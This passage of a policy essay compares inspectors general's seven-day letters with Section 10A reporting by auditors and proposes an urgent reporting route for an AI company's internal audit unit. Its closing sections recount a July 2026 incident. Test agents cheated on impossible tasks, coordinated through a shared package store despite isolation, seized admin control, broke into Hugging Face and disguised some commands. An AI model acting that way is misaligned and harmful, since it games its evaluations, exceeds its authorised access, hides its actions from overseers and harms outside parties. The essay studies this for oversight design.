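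Removals that followed a letter to Congress would bear most directly on the seven-day letter, but the evidence about them is unclear. Rocque told Congress on 2 April that she would examine the effects of the department's staff cuts. Government Executive's *2 independent watchdogs quietly replaced by Trump* (2025) reports that the president notified Congress on 14 April that he was replacing her, though that attempt came to nothing. She sent her letter on 23 May, and he sent Congress a similar notice 12 days later. The letter can't have caused the first attempt, which came 39 days earlier, but the review might have. When her replacement took over in July, she went back to being deputy IG.

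Joe Allen's case may be closer. He was acting IG of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. His removal is certain, because FHFA-OIG (2025) released the White House email of 1 November 2025 that ended his position "effective immediately". The evidence for a planned letter comes only from three anonymous sources, who told Reuters that Allen was preparing to notify Congress that the agency was not cooperating with his office (Lynch, Prentice and Taylor, *Trump ousts watchdog of US housing regulator involved in mortgage probes*).

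Allen's dismissal may have had another motive. Four people told Reuters that he received notice after he tried to give information to the prosecutors handling the case against Letitia James, New York's attorney general, whom the agency's director, Bill Pulte, had accused of mortgage fraud. Three of the four said the director would typically have known about a letter like Allen's, but Reuters could not establish whether Pulte did. The White House email doesn't clarify the motive, since its wording almost exactly matches the January emails. Senator Jack Reed (2025), writing with Senator Elizabeth Warren, complained that Congress had received neither notice nor an explanation.

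Allen lost his post while reportedly preparing a letter, but the evidence doesn't establish that he lost it because of the letter, and none of the sources called it a seven-day letter. These distinctions may not matter much to other IGs, who have to consider what might happen if they write. Two acting IGs who complained or planned to complain about obstruction were out of their posts within months.

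Staff in several offices say people have drawn that conclusion. A senior official told NOTUS that career officials serving as acting IGs were "scared to death to do anything". Such officials now run many offices. According to CREW's *Letter in opposition to the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General* (2026), 29 of 72 IG posts were vacant in July 2026. CREW, an advocacy group, opposes the administration's policy, but its figure comes from the IGs' own council.

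In other offices, the reason may be the new IG's view of the job rather than fear. Cheryl Mason was an adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before she became the department's IG. Her office used to publish preliminary alerts about especially alarming problems. It also gave the veterans' committees a week's notice of reports and offered a briefing on any that weren't routine. Mason ended the alerts, which the secretary's office had called a distraction, and now briefs the committees only when a report comes out and only if members ask. She told NOTUS that the alerts were burdensome and had little impact, and that she alone makes the final decisions. Congress has lost some of the milder channels that were supposed to make seven-day letters unnecessary, and no seven-day letter is publicly known to have replaced them.

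Joseph Cuffari, the Department of Homeland Security's IG, did send a letter, despite what Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) called "repeated tacit threats" from Secretary Kristi Noem's office. In early 2026 Noem asked him for a list of all his open work so that she could consider ending some of it. On 2 March he wrote to six committee leaders about obstruction. The Chemical Safety Board letter had waited 287 days for a hearing, but Cuffari's came up at one on 3 March, when Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, raised it with Noem and asked, "Does anybody have any idea how bad it has to be" for an IG to write such a thing. Tillis said he would hold up Senate business until the department answered his questions, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026).

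*Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an essay on the presidential-power website Executive Functions, suggests that Cuffari may have succeeded because the White House also wanted Noem out. She lost her post soon afterwards. The essay also points to Steven Stebbins, an acting IG at the Department of Defense, who completed a very critical report on Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Republican and Democratic leaders of a Senate committee had asked for the report. Powerful people supported both IGs, or at least didn't oppose them.

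The threat of a letter now seems to depend heavily on whether the IG has that kind of support. Most IGs can't count on it, so the threat is probably weaker in most agencies and almost useless in some. Two IGs recently complained to Congress about obstruction and a third reportedly prepared to, all within about nine months. This roughly fits the model if agency heads had become more willing to defy their IGs while a few IGs were still willing to write, but three cases are far too few to be confident about that explanation.

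### Direct letters, defined triggers and a public count

In November 2026, Jay Lerner wrote in *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* that the debate over how to fix the IG system was reaching a critical point. Three changes would directly affect the seven-day letter.

Congress could let IGs send the letter directly to the committees, with a copy to the agency head. IGs already write to Congress directly when they feel they must, sometimes without a specific rule to rely on. In his March letter, Cuffari cited an appropriations law that DHS OIG conceded in a footnote was technically no longer in effect, so he relied instead on an "inherent obligation" to notify Congress. With a clear rule, IGs would not have to improvise a justification.

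In 1977 the Justice Department objected that direct reporting makes an IG answer to two branches of government. That objection is somewhat weaker now, because IGs have had to send their recommendations straight to committees since 2016. A more practical objection is that the agency head would lose the week to reply or fix the problem. Congress could keep the week and require the IG to send the letter on the eighth day if the agency head hasn't, but someone could remove the IG during that week, as may have happened to Allen. Sending the letter directly would prevent removal before the letter is sent only if the IG also stopped warning the agency head in advance, and it wouldn't protect the IG afterwards.

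Congress could also define when an IG must write. An event, such as an agency's refusal to hand over records for 30 days after a written request, would be a better trigger than a sum of money, because agencies differ so much in size. Cuffari's office asked for access to one intelligence database on 3 April 2025, and he told the committees about it 333 days later. With a 30-day trigger, they could have known in early May 2025. A fixed trigger would also make the letter less personal, because an IG could tell an angry secretary that the law required it.

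A strict rule requiring a letter for every refusal would make letters routine. Cuffari listed 11 refusals, which might have meant 11 letters. Tillis reacted so strongly because he thought an IG would write only if things were very bad, and he would probably have been less alarmed if letters came often. An IG who didn't want to send a letter could also keep the deadline from starting by never making the request in writing.

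The easiest change would be for each IG to publish an annual count of the letters the office had sent, leaving out the contents of any that were classified. The count alone would be of little use, because a number near zero could mean either that the threat of a letter always works or that nobody believes it. IGs would also need to report how often they had threatened to send a letter and what the agency did next. But some agency heads give in because nobody will find out, and they might resist more if they expected the threats to be made public. Publishing only government-wide totals, a year or two late, would partly address this problem.

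The present council of IGs would be the natural choice to collect the figures, since an earlier council, which President Reagan set up in 1981, ran the surveys of the 1980s. But in November 2025 the White House budget office was blocking the present council's funding, according to Government Executive's *Housing regulator watchdog ousted, another in Trump’s ongoing replacement of acting inspectors* (2025). A House bill would abolish the council and give some of its work to the budget office. Roth, Dahl and colleagues (2026), a group of former IGs, urged Congress in July to reject the bill. GAO would be a safer choice, since it works for Congress and has asked IGs the question twice before, though it last published the answers 15 years ago.

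## How auditors in private companies escalate serious problems

A large company usually has two sets of auditors. Its internal audit unit checks the company's own controls and reports to the board as well as to management, so it is the closest thing a company has to an IG's office. An outside accounting firm audits the financial statements published for investors. Under professional standards, internal auditors escalate concerns only as far as the board. US law sometimes requires the outside firm to report to a regulator, and Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act gives the firm a fallback route that the seven-day rule lacks.

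### From the internal auditor to the board

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, sets the rules for internal auditors in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). Auditors have had to conform to them since 9 January 2025, according to the Chartered IIA, the British institute. The standards are professional rules, not law, and they bind auditors more than their employers.

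Under Standard 11.5, when there is a disagreement about risk, the chief audit executive, who leads the audit unit, first raises the concern with the managers responsible. If they can't agree, and the chief audit executive concludes that management has accepted more risk than the company's own limits allow, the chief audit executive discusses it with senior management. If that fails too, "the matter must be escalated to the board", according to the standard's text as reprinted in *Lesson 13*, a course from SIAAB, the Illinois board on internal auditing. The directors then decide what to do. Under the standard, the chief audit executive is not responsible for resolving the risk.

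None of these steps has a deadline. The accompanying guidance suggests that the chief audit executive and the board agree in advance on how quickly to raise such matters. It also recommends a written record of the risk, management's reason for not acting, the date of the discussion and the name of the person who accepted the risk. Recording the name may do more good than the rest of the record, because few managers would want to be identified as having accepted a risk that led to an accident.

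The test for escalation has become more precise. The IIA's *Standard 2600*, in the version in force from 2017, covered any risk that "may be unacceptable to the organization". The current test is whether the risk exceeds the organization's "risk appetite or risk tolerance". This gives the chief audit executive a definite limit to cite, but it also gives the company more control over when the standard applies, because its board can set limits so high that they are rarely exceeded. People outside the company might tolerate much less risk than those limits allow, though the guidance does mention harm to employees and "other stakeholders" as a possible effect of excessive risk.

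The standards give less guidance when the board is the problem. The guidance on ethics recommends that the chief audit executive report a senior manager's misconduct to the board, and the chairman's misconduct to the entire board. It gives no further step if every board member is involved. In organisations without a board, the standards treat whoever governs at the top as the board, which can mean the head of the organisation and senior management. The chief audit executive may then have to escalate a risk to the same people who accepted it.

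### What the standards allow outside the company

The standards don't forbid internal auditors to report outside the company, but they provide no general route for doing so. Standard 1.3 requires auditors who find a violation of law or regulation to report it to people or bodies with authority to act, "as specified in laws, regulations, and applicable policies and procedures". A regulator can be one of those bodies only if a law or the company's own policy specifies it. Standard 5.2 bars auditors from giving confidential information to "unauthorized parties" unless the auditors have a legal or professional responsibility to do so.

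Standard 11.3 requires the chief audit executive to seek advice from lawyers, senior management or both "as required" before releasing final audit results outside the company, unless the law provides otherwise. This requirement to consult does not give them a veto, but it does give management advance notice, much as the pass-through rule does for an agency head.

Suppose an internal auditor finds a dangerous but lawful practice, and the board decides to accept it. The auditor has done everything the standards require and has nowhere else to take the matter, whereas an IG in a similar position could write a seven-day letter or telephone a congressional committee. But because the standards defer so much to company policy, a company could probably write a policy that lets its auditors report such matters outside the company without breaking the standards.

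### How Section 10A works

Congress added Section 10A in December 1995 through a law that also made it harder for defrauded investors to sue companies and their accountants. Representatives Ron Wyden and Ed Markey sponsored the section, according to a letter from Representative John Dingell (Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats, 2003). It applies to outside firms that audit companies supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator.

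Under 15 U.S.C. *§ 78j–1*, an illegal act is any violation of a law or of a regulation with the force of law. An auditor who becomes aware of a possible illegal act must determine whether it is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it might affect the company's financial statements. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must then inform management and make sure that the audit committee, the group of independent directors who oversee the audit, is also informed. If the act has a material effect on the financial statements and the company fails to take timely and appropriate action, the auditor must report to the full board when that failure is reasonably expected to warrant a nonstandard audit report or the auditor's resignation. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy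 doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must give its own report to the SEC within the next business day, even if it resigns.

| Who acts | What the law requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Determine whether an illegal act is likely and how it could affect the financial statements | None |
| Auditor | Inform management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential | As soon as practicable |
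| Auditor | Report to the full board if the act is material and nobody has dealt with it properly | As soon as practicable |
| Company | Notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice | One business day after the board receives the report |
| Auditor | If no copy arrives, send the report to the SEC | One more business day |

The auditor must reach three conclusions before making the report to the board. The first is that the illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements. The second is that senior management has not taken "timely and appropriate" action and the board has not made them do so. The third is that this failure is serious enough that the auditor would expect to resign or depart from the standard audit report.

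In the last step, the auditor must send the report whether or not it resigns, so its only choice is whether to keep the client. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) describes the step differently, saying the auditor "must resign the engagement or furnish a copy" of the report. One paragraph of the statute does offer that choice, but the next requires an auditor who resigns to send the report anyway, by the same deadline. Without that second paragraph, an auditor could have avoided the duty by resigning.

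The fallback route's trigger is also sensible because the auditor only has to check whether a copy of the company's notice has arrived, not find out whether the company told the SEC. If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the auditor should have a copy of the notice by the end of Tuesday. If no copy arrives by then, the auditor must write to the SEC by the end of Wednesday.

Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against an auditor over the report's findings. The SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to send the report, along with anyone else who caused the failure, while the seven-day rule has no comparable penalty.

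The statute is less clear about an auditor who resigns before reporting to the board. Its paragraph on resignation covers an auditor who quits after the company has failed to notify the SEC, by which time the board already has the report. A footnote in GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) says that Section 10A still applies to auditors who resign, but it doesn't explain how an auditor who has left would complete the remaining steps.

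### How many reports the SEC receives

The SEC received six Section 10A reports in roughly the first four years, up to 14 December 1999, and another 23 by 15 May 2003. The average rose from about 1.5 a year to 6.7. The increase may reflect the accounting scandals of those years, including Enron's collapse, or the SEC's first cases against auditors for failing to report, which it filed in October 2000.

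Later figures are unreliable. The SEC's 2025 statement gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years, which would make roughly 145 in total. But the SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2014* (2014) gave the same average over "15 years", when the requirement was almost 19 years old, so someone may have copied the number from an earlier document without recalculating it.

The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) provides firmer evidence that the number is small. It explains that the agency let its paperwork approval for the rule expire in 2021 because it receives fewer than ten reports a year, too few to need approval.

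Francine McKenna (2012), who wrote about the audit industry, asked the SEC under the Freedom of Information Act for annual counts of Section 10A notices from January 2007 to September 2011. The SEC refused. Its rule, which FindLaw reproduces, classifies the notices as investigative records and exempts them from such requests. The SEC also told her that a computer system for tracking the notices, which had been under development in 2003, was still not in use. GAO told her it had not reviewed the subject since 2003.

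The published totals also do not separate notices sent by companies from reports that auditors sent after a company failed to send one. Nobody outside the SEC can therefore tell how often, if ever, auditors have had to send their own reports.

Five or so reports a year is a much higher rate than 13 known seven-day letters since 1978, but there are also far more companies than agencies. GAO reported that companies filed about 2,800 notices of a change of auditor in fiscal 2002. Even if those notices came from only 2,000 companies, and no other companies had auditors, 6.7 reports a year would be one for every 300 years of a company's operation. The true rate must be lower, because many companies kept the same auditor that year. From 2008 to 2010, IGs sent one seven-day letter for every 186 years of an office's operation. The comparison is rough, since most federal agencies are much larger than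 most companies, but it gives no sign that a fallback route makes urgent reports common.

### Why auditors send so few

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants told GAO that companies usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor raises it, often with help from lawyers, but the institute had not studied the question. IGs give much the same explanation for why there are so few seven-day letters, and both groups were describing their own success.

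The explanation is more plausible here, however, because Section 10A requires a report to the SEC only if nobody has fixed the problem. The SEC likewise attributes the low numbers to the "high reporting threshold". It also argues that the duty gives auditors "additional leverage" over management, because they can warn a reluctant client that the law will soon require a report.

Cases against auditors are the best evidence that quiet correction is only part of the explanation. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for allegedly failing to report illegal acts under Section 10A, about one for every four reports it had received. Six had ended in settlements, five with suspensions from practising before the SEC for one to ten years and one with penalties. The seven were only the cases the SEC found and chose to pursue. No similar record exists for seven-day letters, because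 nobody prosecutes an IG for not sending one.

The SEC was also finding many accounting problems by other means. Its enforcement staff told GAO that they had processed about 600 cases in the last fiscal year, about 23% of which involved accounting or auditing. That is roughly 138 cases in a year, compared with fewer than seven Section 10A reports. Many of the 138 would not have required a report, because the company was already fixing the problem or the auditor had never noticed it.

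An auditor's duty to report begins only when the auditor becomes aware of a possible illegal act, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to look too closely. Section 10A partly addresses this by requiring every audit to include procedures designed to detect illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the accounts. In April 2011 the SEC used that requirement against Indian firms in the PricewaterhouseCoopers network over the fraud at the company Satyam, accusing them of inadequate checks rather than of finding the fraud and keeping quiet.

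The threat of punishment for not reporting seems to have faded after 2003. When McKenna asked for cases brought between January 2007 and September 2011 against auditors who had failed to report, the SEC found no records of any. Those years included the financial crisis, and auditors probably didn't send every report they should have, so the SEC had probably stopped looking for missing reports or preferred to bring other charges.

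McKenna also pointed to auditors who resigned from companies based in China. In two months of 2011, more than 24 such companies disclosed auditor resignations, accounting irregularities or both, and some of the resignation letters mentioned possible illegal acts under Section 10A. She could not find out whether those auditors had also reported to the SEC. A public resignation might alert investors faster than a confidential report, but it may leave out the details an investigator needs.

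Dingell, who had asked for GAO's review, wrote to the SEC's chairman in October 2003 that "the numbers are abysmal" and blamed conflicts of interest among auditors. Companies pay the firms that audit them, so an auditor who reports a client can expect to lose the fees. That is a plausible reason not to report, but the figures can't show how often it was the actual reason.

### Section 10A and the seven-day rule compared

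| Point | Seven-day rule | Section 10A |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The IG becomes aware of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem | The auditor concludes that the company has not properly dealt with a material illegal act |
| Carrier | The agency head, who must forward the IG's own report | The company, which may summarise the auditor's report |
| Deadline | Seven calendar days | One business day |
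| Recipient | Committees of Congress | The SEC |
| Fallback route | None | The auditor sends the report within one more business day |

Section 10A requires a report in fewer situations than the seven-day rule allows. An IG can send a seven-day letter about waste, danger or incompetence, even if no one has broken the law and the agency is already fixing the problem. An outside auditor has no duty to tell the SEC about a dangerous product that is legal, or about a crime too small to matter to the accounts. Section 10A also requires a report only if the company has failed to act. IGs apply the same condition to seven-day letters, but by custom rather than by law.

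The pass-through rule protects the auditor's words better than Section 10A, which lets a company send the SEC a summary that the company could soften. But the auditor receives a copy of the notice and would have a chance to spot a misleading summary and object.

The shorter deadline does not necessarily mean faster reporting, because the fixed deadlines begin only after the auditor has reported to the board. Before that, the auditor must judge whether the company's response was "timely and appropriate", and a company might delay the report by months by promising an internal investigation. An IG is supposed to report "immediately" and does not have to wait to see whether the agency acts.

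Who receives the report probably matters more. The SEC has investigators and can take a company to court, whereas a congressional committee mostly has to rely on hearings, subpoenas and publicity. SEC officials told GAO that they had investigated all of the first 29 reports. By May 2003 the agency had brought actions against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. Some of those 11 companies had gone out of business or had little money, and others had corrected the problem to the SEC's satisfaction.

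But a regulator can lose interest too. Cornerstone Research's *Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* found that the SEC's accounting and auditing actions fell by 68% in 2025, to a fifth of their average over the previous eight years. The public is unlikely to find out if the SEC ignores a confidential report, whereas a member of Congress who thinks a committee is ignoring a seven-day letter can complain publicly.

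### What a fallback route changes

The clearest benefit of a fallback route is that the head of an organisation gains very little by withholding a report. Under a rule like Section 10A's, the intelligence community's IG would have had to send the 2019 complaint about President Trump to the committees himself, 22 days before they received it. The Justice Department could still have argued that the complaint fell outside the law altogether, and that the fallback duty therefore didn't apply.

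A fallback route would probably not have changed what happened with the three seven-day letters whose histories are known, because the agency heads forwarded all three, apparently on time. The IGs had difficulties before and after delivery.

A fallback route also can't help until the auditor has decided to make a formal report. Section 10A's fines and its protection from lawsuits affect that decision more directly, and an auditor can tell an angry client that the law requires the report. Even so, the SEC accused several auditors of staying silent. Fear of retaliation could be a greater obstacle for IGs, because an IG can lose their job, while an accounting firm that loses one client usually has others.

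Section 10A gives internal auditors no reporting duty or channel of their own, but it may help them indirectly. An outside auditor must act on information about a possible illegal act, however the auditor learns of it, and under the IIA's standards the chief audit executive should build a relationship with outside auditors. An internal auditor whose board has ignored an illegal act could therefore tell the outside firm, if company policy allows the firm to see the information. The firm would then have to follow the steps in Section 10A, which could end with a report to the SEC. This works only for illegal acts that are material to the financial statements, and it depends on the outside auditor's judgment at every stage before the board receives the report.

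## Whether an AI company's audit unit could have an equivalent

Several US states have passed laws requiring the largest AI companies to report some serious incidents to the government. The duty falls on the company, so its managers decide what counts as an incident and how to describe it. An internal audit unit that could report directly to an outside body would provide a second account, from people whose job is to check those managers. A company could set this up by policy, because the internal audit standards allow it.

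### Who checks safety inside the companies

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly buy narrow checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists outside tests of particular abilities, such as deception and hacking, and certificates for information security. It found little evidence that anyone checks a company's governance and controls as a whole, or whether the company follows its own safety framework. However, some companies may have audit units they don't advertise.

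OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident discussed below describes two relevant bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees safety and security. Neither is an internal audit unit in the profession's sense, because the advisory group helps managers make the decisions that an auditor would later check, and the committee is better placed to receive an auditor's report than to write one.

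Under commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, a company must make someone responsible for assessing how well it manages systemic risk and must have the results reported to its board or an equivalent body. As Gomez and colleagues explain, the code lets the company choose who does the assessment. An internal audit unit would satisfy the commitment, but the commitment doesn't require the results to be reported beyond the board.

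### What the companies must tell governments

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute.

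California also has a rough counterpart to the semiannual report. Large developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The important difference is that the developer, unlike an inspector general, is reporting on itself.

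New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

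Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which starts in 2027 and requires an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices. No other US jurisdiction required this at the time, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026).

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
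| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

The federal government may yet override these laws. President Trump's December 2025 executive order promised a federal standard to replace state rules, and the White House published an outline of it in March 2026. But two earlier attempts in Congress had failed, as *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) recounts. In November 2026 New York was registering companies, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still described the federal government as grappling with similar questions.

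A bigger limitation is the states' definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories. Three require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

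In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report, mainly because it was hard to show a greater risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

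Arnold and Llerena also wrote that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. A month later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which estimates that about 7% of the agents' records contained commands the agents had disguised, all on a small scale. A lawyer could now make a better case that the incident involved deception. But a duty to report is of limited use if a company has to investigate for a month to find out whether it applies.

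An auditor may already be able to report an incident to the state. SB 53 requires California to accept incident reports from members of the public as well as from developers, according to the bill summary that Sidley reproduces. An auditor presumably counts as a member of the public, but has duties of confidentiality to an employer and no rule specifying when to report.

### The case for internal audit, and the doubts

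Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, was among the first to argue that AI companies should adopt internal audit, an ordinary part of corporate governance. He uses the standard three-lines model, in which the teams that build and sell the product manage its risks, and specialist teams such as security and compliance support and challenge them. Internal audit is independent of both and tells the board whether their work is effective.

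He argues that a board needs that help because a model can develop dangerous abilities without anyone predicting or noticing them, and because a company can't easily stop a released model from causing harm. Frontier developers also did not seem to follow best practice in managing risk. An audit unit could find the practices that weren't working, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and give whistleblowers someone to contact.

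Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The studies are encouraging, but the association may arise because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors. Fraud also takes fairly familiar forms, while an auditor at an AI company would often be looking for something that has not happened before.

He acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that its value depends on the auditors' ability, and that senior management can capture it. Capture matters most here, because a route to an outside body gives an independent-minded auditor more leverage but does nothing about one who has come to see things as management does. Some inspectors general have reportedly been captured in this way, even though they have had a route to Congress since 1978.

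Gomez and colleagues compare options for what to audit. Checking a model's behaviour gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly and the work can delay a release. With major releases about every 110 days, an annual check of behaviour would cover roughly one model in three. Checks on surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay valid for longer. Checks on governance, including who can stop a test and how warnings reach senior leaders, need the fewest resources and stay valid longest.

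They also suggest pairing a chief audit executive inside the company with outside specialists. That would suit an urgent reporting route, since few people are both career auditors and able to read the logs of a thousand AI agents.

### A possible design

The design below is analysis and does not describe any company's practice. It borrows from the seven-day letter and from Section 10A, under which an outside auditor must write to the securities regulator if the company does not.

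| Part | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A short list of events, plus anything the chief audit executive considers equally serious |
| Sender | The chief audit executive, or a named deputy |
| Carrier | The chief executive, or nobody, depending on the version |
| Deadline | One day for a danger that may be continuing, seven days for anything slower |
| Recipient | The board's safety committee at once, then a regulator |
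| Fallback route | The auditor sends the report if no proof of delivery arrives by the deadline |
| Protection of the sender | A two-thirds vote of the independent directors before dismissal, with written reasons to the regulator |
| Routine report | Twice a year, with counts of urgent reports and of warnings that made them unnecessary |

**The trigger.** "Particularly serious or flagrant" has left inspectors general free to raise the bar until almost nothing clears it, so events would work better. Four seem suitable:

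- An AI system gains access, inside or outside the company, that nobody authorised.
- AI agents get around a barrier meant to keep them apart, or defeat the monitoring of their work.
- The company breaks a commitment in its published safety framework and does not correct it within 30 days.
- Managers withhold records for five working days after the auditor asks for them in writing.

The events involving AI systems resemble the triggers that OpenAI is developing for its internal escalation of misbehaviour by models. Both cover only misbehaviour that succeeds. Arnold and Llerena quote an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If an auditor reported every such attempt, people would soon stop reading the reports.

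The auditor can't act on an event until they hear about it. Security alerts normally go to engineers on call, so the audit unit would need a copy of every serious alert.

**The recipient.** None of the obvious candidates has everything that a congressional committee has.

| Recipient | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | Question managers and press for a halt | It belongs to the company and may have accepted the risk |
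| Trust that appoints directors | Replace the board over time | It is slow, and depends on the company's own charter |
| State regulator | Investigate or enforce, as far as its law allows | Its law may not cover the problem |
| Government AI institute | Judge how serious the problem is technically | It may have no power to make the company act |

The audit unit should report to the board committee first because the committee can act within hours, but reporting only to the committee would do no more than the internal audit standards already require. A state regulator is the most practical outside recipient. In California, officials may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). For OpenAI, California's attorney general is another possible recipient, since KQED notes that the company's restructuring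 was tied to an agreement with him.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A company that wants its auditors to use this reporting route should therefore promise them protection by contract. It should also require the deputy to send the report if the chief audit executive loses the job before the deadline. Joe Allen, the acting inspector general at the housing finance regulator, lost his post while reportedly preparing a letter to Congress.

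A count of urgent reports, like a count of seven-day letters, would mean little by itself. The routine report should therefore also show how often the auditor warned management that an urgent report was coming, and what management did next. It should give the date each person in the chain received each report, so that an outsider can see who was slow.

California will publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents from 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The state could include the totals in them, but companies would have little anonymity because so few are large enough to be covered.

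A company could also drop the arrangement when it became inconvenient, as Agriculture Secretary Earl Butz did with his department's inspector general in 1974. Short of a statute, the safest place for it is the safety framework that SB 53 requires developers to publish, which must describe their governance practices. Removing the arrangement from a public document would at least attract attention. OpenAI released a document of this kind in 2026, which CIO Dive describes as a response to SB 53 and the EU code.

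### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards off. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that they all used.

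About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating.

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the first confirmed intrusion on 11 July. The dates come from OpenAI.

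| Date | What staff found | Days before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 46 |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network scanning to agents that were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other systems | 14 |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | 6 |

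On 27 June the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI responded much more strongly, taking Artifactory offline, rebuilding it, blocking the flaws it knew about and reporting the weakness to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating, or why that mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet just after midnight.

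Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, connected the two events on 20 July and told the public the next day.

### Three versions of the route

Suppose that the chief audit executive learned what the responders learned on 5 July, recognised a trigger and wrote a report that evening. This assumption is generous, but it allows a fair comparison of when the report would have reached an outside body.

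| Version | With a seven-day deadline | With a one-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Through the chief executive | 12 July, or never | 6 July, or never |
| Through the chief executive, with a fallback route one day later | 12 July, or 13 July by the fallback route | 6 July, or 7 July by the fallback route |
| Direct from the auditor | 5 July | 5 July |

A seven-day deadline is too slow. Counted from the evening of 5 July, it would have allowed the report to arrive as late as 12 July, five days after OpenAI restarted the tests and a day after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended on 8 July, also after the restart. California's 15-day deadline would have ended on 20 July, when OpenAI was already working out what its agents had done.

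An early report might have influenced the decision to restart, but there was little time. OpenAI opened its security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, and the first agents in METR's records started 49 hours later, at about 21:00 on 7 July. A one-day deadline plus another day for the fallback route would have left the recipient an hour to read the report and object, whereas sending it directly would have left two days.

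A report on 27 June would have made the choice of version much less important. Even with seven days to forward it, the chief executive would have had to send it by 4 July, a week before the intrusion. Giving the auditor a clear trigger and a copy of the alert could have gained more time than any change to the route. But the auditor might not have written a report, since the engineers who understood the system best had just judged that the test could continue. In hindsight, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

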